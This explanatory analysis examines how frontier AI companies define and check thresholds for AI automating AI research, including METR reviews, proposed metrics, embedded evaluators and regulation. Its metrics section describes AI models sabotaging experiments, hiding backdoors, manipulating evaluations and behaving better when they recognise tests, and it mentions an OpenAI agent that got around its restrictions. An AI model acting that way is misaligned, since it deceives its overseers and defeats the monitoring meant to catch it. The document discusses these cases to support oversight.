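The most detailed test is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. AI can cross the threshold in two ways. One is to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate.
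2. The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. More staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity don't count.
3. If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

The rate has to be double each of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without such a contribution, over at least three generations of models.

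OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ranks dangerous abilities as High or Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High in self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown either by an agent that outperforms human research scientists (the leading indicator) or by a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from the model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months (the lagging indicator). OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

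Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has critical levels for machine-learning research. Under the September 2025 wording, AI reaches one level when its use has sped up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the other when it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same total cost. Version 3.1, from April 2026, merged this area with misalignment, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update. The new version also introduced "tracked" levels, which in the merged area cover a model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation.

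| Threshold | Test | Compared with | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: substitution | Models could replace all research scientists and research engineers | Five times the cost of those staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, outside review |
| Anthropic: acceleration | Progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of AI | Expected rate without AI; fastest observed rate without AI | As above | As above |
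| OpenAI: High | Each researcher gains the equivalent of a mid-career engineer | The same researchers in 2024 | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | Stronger security; adequate safeguards before release |
| OpenAI: Critical | An agent better than human research scientists, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time | Equivalent progress in 2024 | As above | Safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
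| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates | A corporate governance body | Security measures; an approved safety case before general release |
| Google DeepMind: automation | AI could do the work of any team that improves AI | Cost of the team | As above | As above, and for large-scale internal use |

Anthropic and OpenAI set very different numerical thresholds for speed. If a generation of models used to take 20 weeks, it would take ten at Anthropic's threshold and four at OpenAI's. Two companies could therefore be moving at the same pace, with one above its threshold and the other far below its own. Google DeepMind gives no number, so it has to judge whether a doubling of the pace, or a 50% rise, is "substantial".

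The job tests leave room for judgement too. "Any team" could mean a single team or every team at Google. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* raises the question of how a superhuman research scientist would differ from current models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. For example, Claude sped up a small training program 52-fold, far more than a person would achieve in a day, but this covers only one step of a researcher's job.

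The post's main complaint is that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has crossed its own line. Outside evaluators examined GPT-5.5 for biological risks, cyber risks and sandbagging, but none examined self-improvement, the only tracked category without an outside evaluation. The commentary on Google DeepMind's framework similarly objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk assessment, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission. The trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report.

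### What a company has to do at the line

A model can speed up research inside a company for months before anyone outside uses it, so a rule that applies only before release comes too late. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. According to the forum post, OpenAI has never defined safeguards good enough for that level, so in practice the rule would halt development. ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* describes a rule that a governance body must approve a safety case before general release. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities.

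Anthropic's threshold doesn't depend on release either, but crossing it doesn't require a pause. The company plans ambitious research projects on security. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from people or models, which it calls "eyes on everything". Its other plans are systematic alignment assessments and tests of its safeguards that find more weaknesses than the participants in its bug-bounty programmes can. The security projects began long before the threshold; Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had already launched them.

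The policy sets a higher standard for the industry. At this threshold, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers or malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive, could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. AI might by then produce much of the evidence about its own safety, so the policy also recommends considering whether AI has manipulated that evidence. Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations unless other companies follow them too.

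One commitment does require Anthropic to delay development as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a model over the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk is contained. The condition about competitors is hard to meet while OpenAI's best models score about as well as Anthropic's.

### How Anthropic's threshold changed

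From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for automated research. The lower one was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The higher one would be met if effective training compute grew as much in one year as it would in two at the average rate for 2018 to 2024.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it rewrote its whole safety policy, and the version now in force has no entry-level threshold for research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

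Models below the higher line are still monitored, even though the lower line has been removed. A separate threshold covers models that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage its work, and Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. But these rules deal with what a model might do wrong. A well-behaved model that could do every junior researcher's job would no longer cross any line specific to automated research.

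The February rewrite was also ambiguous, since readers could take "doubling" to mean doubling what each researcher produces. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve. The current policy gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. At double that rate, one year would bring the gains of two normal years, or about 81-fold (9 × 9).

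The test is demanding. In the example, if computing power still only triples, an 81-fold gain in a year requires methods to become 27 times as efficient, so progress on methods has to be three times as fast. If AI only doubled that pace, the yearly gain would be 3 × 9 = 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the normal rate of progress. With Greenblatt's weights for labour and computing power, tripling the pace would take an uplift of about 7.4.

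The baseline matters as much as the multiple. Under the old policy, Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute grew an average of 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so a doubling of that rate would have meant a gain of more than 1,000-fold in a year. An 81-fold year would count as a doubling against a 9-fold baseline, but as hardly any acceleration against the 35-fold one, at about 1.24 times the normal rate. The 9-fold baseline is only an illustration, so the comparison doesn't show how far the real line moved.

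### From a staff survey to a factor of 1.97

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research with Opus 4.6 or any weaker model was very low. The report relied on tests of the model and a survey of staff who used it. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not adequately support it.

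METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it was small, its answer options were coarse and its questions were badly framed. If 20 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do a researcher's job, up to about 14% of the whole staff could still disagree, and those might be the people who use the model for the hardest work. METR's own research had also shown that people are bad at judging what AI does for them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

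The report also looked for full automation, which was a more basic problem. METR objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, while people still did part of the work.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR's agreement is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but it doesn't show that the procedure is reliable, because a company can't base a release decision on evidence that appears only after the release.

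By April, the question was about the rate of progress rather than full automation. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that AI was well short of doubling that rate.

Later reports make the card's April estimate, that doubling the pace of progress would take a fortyfold uplift, look doubtful. Brinsa describes informal emoji polls on Slack in October, in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about twelvefold on average. If progress scales as a power of uplift, the card's estimate implies that a twelvefold uplift would make progress only about 1.6 times as fast, but METR thinks the pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. The polls may overstate the uplift, but that would make the discrepancy larger, because a smaller uplift would then have produced the same acceleration.

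In Anthropic's August report, the estimate was much closer to the line. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not yet believe it had doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold.

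METR's figure of 1.97 came from one of the leading indicators in this private version. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". In its November review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the report covered. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards "not crossed".

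The gap between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure. On an index that used to rise 14 points a year, a factor of 1.97 means a rise of 27.6 points a year and a factor of 2 means 28. Epoch AI's confidence interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is almost seven points wide. If the uncertainty around an estimate of 1.97 follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, the true factor has a 46% chance of exceeding 2. With an estimate of 2.03, the chance would be 54%. The evidence is practically the same, but a company that only checks whether its estimate is above 2 would reach opposite conclusions.

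"Not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate at a factor of 1.2, so readers of the public report couldn't tell that the company was just below its own threshold.

### The threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

Anthropic next revised its position in a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner compares three versions of it. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, Anthropic added that this had happened before, and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.

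On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision.

A day earlier, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The card also said the model did not seem close to being able to replace all of the company's researchers. The two documents are compatible, because the card describes only this model, while the filing describes where Anthropic expects its research to go.

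Cotra had already concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line, but for a different reason, which was METR's assessment that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, mainly because of AI. Because that progress has already happened, the argument would hold even if Anthropic's expectations turned out to be wrong. However, it depends on METR's central estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3.

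Anthropic relies on expectations because much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. Benchmark scores reflect research from months earlier, and by the time they show an acceleration, the next models may already be in use inside the company. A safety rule that required a clear trend would take effect after the acceleration it was meant to govern, so it makes sense to include expectations in the rule.

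However, outsiders can't check an expectation against models that don't exist yet. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It also removed material, including forecasts for future models, from METR's public assessment to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Responsible Scaling Officer and one of the two people who make the decision, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

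It is also unclear which duties the November decision triggers. The policy requires an outside review whenever a risk report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic says that it has met the threshold but Mythos 5.2 has not. Taken literally, this could mean the threshold applies to the company while no model yet counts as highly capable. But the measures planned for the threshold include outside review without mentioning that condition, which suggests the duty applies anyway. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy.

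### Faster than what?

Cotra and Anthropic agree that the threshold has been met, but METR's figures don't settle the matter, because the policy has two baselines. Suppose that progress is now 2.0 times as fast as before October 2025, and that AI causes 80% of the increase, as METR guesses. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. Suppose also that Anthropic once improved 25% faster than its earlier average for three generations of models, with little help from AI. The policy's comparisons then give different answers:

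| Pace | Baseline | Factor | Doubled? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Observed, 2.0 | Average before October 2025, 1.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Observed, 2.0 | Expected today without AI, 1.2 | 1.67 | No |
| Observed, 2.0 | Fastest extended pace without AI, 1.25 | 1.6 | No |
| Expected next year, 2.6 | Expected without AI, 1.2 | 2.17 | Yes |
| Expected next year, 2.6 | Fastest extended pace without AI, 1.25 | 2.08 | Yes |

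The first row of the table gives METR's published comparison, which uses the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. That average equals the policy's "fastest" pace only if Anthropic's progress was steady. With the table's figures, Anthropic's observed progress would not have met the company's test, but its expected progress would, which is the position Anthropic took. This doesn't confirm Anthropic's reasoning, because the 1.25 and 2.6 are invented and other plausible values would change the result.

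The baseline also depends on what caused the acceleration in late 2025. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up, and that AI later helped to sustain it. If Anthropic counted part of that period as progress made without significant help from AI, the baseline would rise and the threshold would be harder to reach. Attributing the whole period to AI would lower the baseline.

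The test considers AI's role in the speedup in two places. The second condition is lenient, since AI only has to be a plausible and substantial cause of the doubling. But the comparison with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI is strict, because it excludes speedups from other causes. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the overall pace has to reach 2.67 times the old one, because the pace without AI would then be 1.33 times the old one, and 2.67 ÷ 1.33 = 2. If AI accounts for 50%, no increase is enough, because the pace without AI would rise by half as much as the total, and the ratio between them would approach two without reaching it.

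### Why the work changes first

Claude's share of Anthropic's production code rose from a few percent to over 80% in about fifteen months, and the share of research and development it led rose from under 1% to about 26% between February and August 2026. In August, Anthropic still judged that the acceleration was below its threshold. This is possible because the threshold measures the rate of progress, which can change little even when the work changes a great deal.

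Part of the reason is that faster researchers still need chips, as the example with 27-fold and 81-fold gains shows. The other part is delay. Suppose agents take over most of the coding in January, the first model to use methods they helped develop is finished in May, and the company releases a new model every two months. If it takes three models to establish a new trend, the company won't have the evidence until September, eight months after the work changed.

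Reporting adds further delay. Anthropic's policy allows up to 30 days between the date a risk report covers and its publication, and up to six months between reports. METR's review of the July models appeared on 5 November, just over 16 weeks after the date it covered. If the pace of progress had doubled, those 16 weeks would have brought as much progress as more than seven months at the old rate.

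The substitution test can lag even further behind. It requires models to replace *all* of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, so it would not be met even if AI could do 95% of their work but people still had to choose the experiments. The company would be almost unrecognizable by then, but the rule would apply only if progress had doubled or the company expected it to.

An earlier threshold could use a measure of who does the work, such as Anthropic's index of the research that Claude leads. A threshold of 10% would have triggered further analysis between February and August, before Anthropic judged that progress had doubled. It would measure danger poorly, because leading a thousand trivial tasks matters less than grading one safety test. It would also need a more independent judge, since Claude currently assigns the levels of AI involvement. But it could signal when to investigate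 more closely without requiring a forecast or an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

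## What should companies report, and who can check it?

Outsiders could spot the automation of AI research earlier if all companies reported the same figures and someone independent checked them. Currently, each company chooses which figures to report. Anthropic publishes the share of research that Claude leads, OpenAI publishes agent-workdays per human workday, and MiniMax reports 30 to 50% without stating what that is a percentage of. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics that any frontier company could track. They measure how much of the research AI does (extent), how fast AI is improving (progress), and whether people still understand and control the work (oversight).

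### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues rated how feasible each metric is, and the costs in this table follow those ratings. They also describe benchmark scores as leading indicators and warn that many of the other metrics lag. The remaining leading and lagging labels are based on what each metric counts.

| Metric | What it counts | Question | Leads or lags | Cost | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
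| 1. Research benchmarks | Scores on tasks such as replicating papers | Extent, progress | Leads | Low | Training on the tests; publishing only good scores |
| 2. Team comparisons | Results of AI alone, people alone and both together | All three | Leads | Moderate | Weak human teams; tasks that favour one side |
| 3. Planted sabotage | Share of staged sabotage attempts that monitoring catches | Oversight | Leads | Moderate to high | Staging only obvious attempts |
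| 4. Misalignment tests | How often models deceive, sabotage or hack rewards in tests | Oversight | Leads | Low | Models that recognise tests and behave better |
| 5. Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed score | Extent, progress | Lags | Low to moderate | Gains that come from larger training runs |
| 6. Staff surveys | Reported use of AI and gains from it | All three | Lags, except for forecasts | Low | Leading questions; poor self-knowledge |
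| 7. High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Extent, oversight | Lags | Moderate to high | Staff who play down AI's part |
| 8. Time allocation | How researchers divide their working hours | Extent, oversight | Lags | Moderate | Relabelled tasks; review windows left open |
| 9. Defect reviews | Share of AI's outputs that have defects, by level of human review | Oversight | Lags | Moderate to high | A narrow definition of "defect" |
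| 10. Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI to undermine real research work | Oversight | Lags | Moderate to high | Weak monitoring; generous explanations |
| 11. Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | All three | Lags | Low to moderate | Moving staff to other job categories |
| 12. Compute by use | Computing power for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Extent | Lags | Low to moderate | Relabelling agents' work |
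| 13. Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Extent | Lags | Low | Internal prices; moving costs between budgets |
| 14. Permission lists | What agents may do without human approval | Extent, oversight | Leads | Low to moderate | Approvals that people give without looking |

Many of the metrics are more useful together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work become more common, the company has a problem that neither figure would show alone.

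### Capital share

Capital share is the fraction of a company's research spending that goes to computing. As agents take over work from people, spending should shift from salaries to computing. Companies already keep the necessary accounts, and standard tax definitions of research spending make comparisons easier.

Take an invented company that spends $100 million a year on research:

| Situation | Computing ($m) | Pay ($m) | Other ($m) | Capital share |
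|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% |
| Agents replace half the researchers | 75 | 15 | 10 | 75% |
| The company doubles its computing for training and experiments | 120 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Chip prices double | 120 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Agents do more of the work, and the company doubles pay to keep its staff | 90 | 60 | 10 | 56% |

The share rises to 75% for three reasons, only one of which is automation. In the last row, the share falls even though AI does more of the work. This could happen in practice, because people may become more valuable while AI still depends on them for some essential step.

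Reporting computing power by use would help show whether agents had replaced staff or the company had done a larger training run. If agents replaced staff, the company would use much more computing power to run agents internally, whereas a larger training run would leave that amount unchanged. MiniMax's accounts imply that at least 77% of its research spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than pay, but they don't show how much of that went on agents.

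A company that designs its own chips, as Google does, could also change its capital share by changing the price it charges itself for computing. If the invented company valued its $60 million of computing at its cost of $30 million, its capital share would fall from 60% to 43%.

### Researchers' time

For this metric, software would sort researchers' on-screen activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and reviewing their output. The company would report the mean and median share of time researchers spend on each. Chan and colleagues would treat a large shift from doing research to directing and reviewing agents as strong evidence of automation.

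These records would also improve estimates of speed. Kwa's model implies that Anthropic's researchers now spend about 17% of their time on coding if code is a poor substitute for other work (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), and 83% if it is a good one (an elasticity of 2). A few weeks of records could rule out at least one of these figures, if time spent directing coding agents is counted as coding.

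The tracking software doesn't record the time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on a walk, and it can't distinguish careful reading from a file left open. If managers rewarded time spent on review, some staff would leave more files open. Employees may also object to constant tracking, and detailed categories could reveal a company's research priorities.

Companies that report the share of time researchers spend on review should also report how much work there is to review, since researchers can spend longer on review while giving each piece of work less attention.

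### Attempts at subversion

In a subversion incident, an AI system tries to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in production code or manipulating an evaluation. For each incident, the company would record the model, the task, how much autonomy the model had, how staff detected the attempt, and the damage it did or could have done. Staff would also judge whether the model was pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

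That judgement can be difficult. The OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot in September got around its restrictions, but it was working on a search task that OpenAI had set. One company might record this as subversion and another as a badly secured environment.

The count also depends on how closely a company monitors its models. Suppose models make 40 attempts in one quarter and the company catches half of them. In the next quarter they make 30, but the company has improved its monitoring and catches 90%. Reported incidents rise from 20 to 27 even though attempts have fallen by 25%. A company could also lower its count by monitoring less.

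Planted sabotage can help companies estimate how many real attempts their monitoring misses. Staff instruct a model to misbehave in a copy of the company's research environment and measure how often the monitoring detects it. If the monitoring catches half of the planted attempts, 20 detections of real attempts suggest a total of about 40. The true number could be much higher, because a model acting on its own might hide its behaviour better than one following a tester's instructions.

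### What the metrics could still miss

Even accurate metrics might give little warning of a sudden acceleration. Suppose AI does 95% of the work instantly and people do the rest, so research goes 20 times as fast as without AI. Automating half of the remaining work raises AI's share by only 2.5 points, to 97.5%, but doubles the pace. Setting research direction is Chan and colleagues' example of a last human step that could hold everything else back.

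The figures companies can most comfortably publish are also among the less informative. Chan and colleagues rate benchmark results and staff surveys as having low commercial sensitivity, but rate AI's role in high-stakes decisions and how companies divide their computing power as highly sensitive. They suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals. Totals give little protection if few companies report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

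Companies would collect most of this information themselves. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention. A company trying to impress investors has an incentive to overstate it. Chan and colleagues recommend that outside organisations check the results or run some of the measurements, such as staff surveys.

### Evaluators inside the companies

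Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing so late misses dangers that arise while a company uses the model internally, and weaknesses in the company's own procedures. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. For research automation, the timing matters most, because testing a finished model can't show how much it has already helped to build its successor.

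Outside evaluators have gained more access to AI companies during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In October, Anthropic went further and began giving six METR staff what it calls employee-like access. They have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

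OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with narrower tasks:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors.
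- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and then plans to test the company's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the arrangement to contract work.

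None of these assignments covers how much of OpenAI's research is automated or how fast the company is progressing, so the new assessors have not checked its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays or its claim to have built a research intern. Apollo's work is directly relevant, though, to whether one model could pass its faults to the next.

The terms are also more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages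 (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Conversations with employees matter because an evaluator can only request documents it knows exist. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. This may well deter an employee with a complaint about management. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

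### What outsiders can learn from hidden evidence

OpenAI can ask its assessors to redact confidential information and to delay publication. Its agreement with Apollo, one of these assessors, doesn't let it remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks, but OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no record of it. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, but not what the statement was.

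Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap for research automation, since a company's newest internal model is the most likely to be helping build its successor. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

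METR, a skilled outside team, saw internal data and concluded that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Readers can't recalculate the figure or judge whether AI caused 80% of the increase, so the value of the assessment depends on METR's competence and honesty.

Testimony can still expose a misleading public statement, as METR's did with the "not yet by a factor of 2" in Anthropic's August report. It can also correct mistakes. METR (2026) pointed out the miscounted survey answer in May and expected Anthropic to amend the report. Nobody could have found that mistake from the published total.

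Anthropic says the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason to withhold evidence that describes training methods, which every competitor could use to make faster progress, but a weaker reason to withhold a ratio of headcounts or an overall capital share. Outsiders can't tell which kind of evidence Anthropic removed, or whether any of it was also embarrassing. Publishing the evidence a year later would do Anthropic less harm, since many of the methods would be out of date.

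Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a second reason to rely on evaluators: some safety information could help malicious users. It also says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, although Bot Mutiny reports that METR used free tokens from the company, mostly for data analysis.

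Evaluators can also lack independence for reasons other than money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR acknowledges the social ties and shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Gyges points out that financial auditors with similar ties would normally have to step aside.

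METR's record partly answers these objections. In May, it published its finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to do that, although METR did agree with the conclusion itself. But the objection about authority stands. Anthropic likens the embedded staff to resident bank examiners, but examiners get their powers from the law, and a bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic could end METR's access. A second team examining the same evidence separately would strengthen the testimony, but it wouldn't give either team any authority.

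### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, comes closest to requiring reports on automated research. Its full requirements apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. As Chan and colleagues note, these developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send regular summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

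The incidents that companies must report under the law overlap with Chan and colleagues' tenth metric. They include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk. A company normally has 15 days to report an incident. Companies do not have to report less serious attempts under this definition, so the state would not get the full count that Chan and colleagues want. The law also does not require a company to disclose how much of its research is automated, how its researchers spend their time or how fast its models are improving.

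New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's approach closely but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. The governor and legislature agreed that it would take effect at the start of 2027.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses the subject more directly. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when they look for serious risks, and companies that sign the code report their assessments to the EU's AI Office. These assessments cover what a model could do, but the code has no metric like capital share or time allocation for tracking how much research a company's models are actually automating.

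Anthropic says that it also signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Companies could keep such a pledge while giving evaluators very different levels of access, as the wide difference between METR's access at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI shows.

### A wait before a new model helps build the next

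In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September and described embedded evaluators as the key step in verifying any promise to pace development.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. That power would partly answer Gyges's objection, because someone other than the company could act on the evaluators' findings. Amodei opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

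An invented example shows roughly how much the wait would slow research. Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model every 120 days. The old model makes its research 1.5 times as fast as people alone, and the new one makes it twice as fast. Without a wait, the company does as much research in each cycle as people alone would do in 240 days. With a 90-day wait, it does 90 × 1.5 + 30 × 2 = 195 days' worth, or 19% less. With a 60-day wait, it does 12.5% less. The slowdown would be modest, and the company would have two or three months to test each model before that model influenced another.

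To enforce the wait, a regulator would have to decide what "helps build" means:

| Possible meaning | What the company could not do during the wait | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any use by research staff | Use the model even to summarise a paper | Would also stop safety researchers from using it |
| Writing code for training or experiments | Merge or run the model's code in those systems | The model could still grade answers or suggest experiments |
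| Producing training data or rewards | Let the model directly shape its successor's weights | The model could still speed up the rest of the research |
| Running research without human approval | Leave the model to choose and launch experiments | Approval could become a formality |

The second and third meanings together would cover most of the ways a model could pass on a fault, while still letting staff test the model. They would leave a loophole if the new model proposed an idea and an older one wrote the code. The rule would also need an exception for safety research. Companies could stretch that exception, because a method for supervising models can also make them more capable.

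"Much stronger" is just as hard to define. At 28 index points a year, a company gains about 7 points in 90 days, which is roughly the width of Epoch AI's confidence interval for a single model. Whether a model crossed a low threshold would therefore often depend on measurement error. A company could also stay below a high threshold by splitting one large internal update into ten small ones, unless the rule compared each update with the last model that had completed the wait.

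The clock also needs a clear starting point. Companies save usable versions of a model throughout training, and one of these might be helping researchers weeks before the final version exists. Inspectors would need logs of which model did each job and lists of what each model was allowed to do. Chan and colleagues' permission lists and breakdown of computing power would provide some of this information, and embedded evaluators could compare the lists with the logs.

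David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to a December report by Axios. The charge is that established companies are asking for rules they can afford and smaller competitors can't. The charge is plausible for risk assessments and embedded evaluators, which cost a smaller company nearly as much as a large one. The wait could burden the leading companies most, because they build the strongest models, but this depends on the definition.

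Suppose a company has to wait before using a new model to build its successor if the model scores at least 10 points more than the company's last one. The leader moves from 160 to 168 and can use its new model immediately. A challenger moves from 140 to 155 and has to wait, although its model is weaker than the one the leader already had. Comparing every model with the best in the industry would spare the challenger the wait, but it would also let any company behind the leader make a large jump and use the new model immediately.
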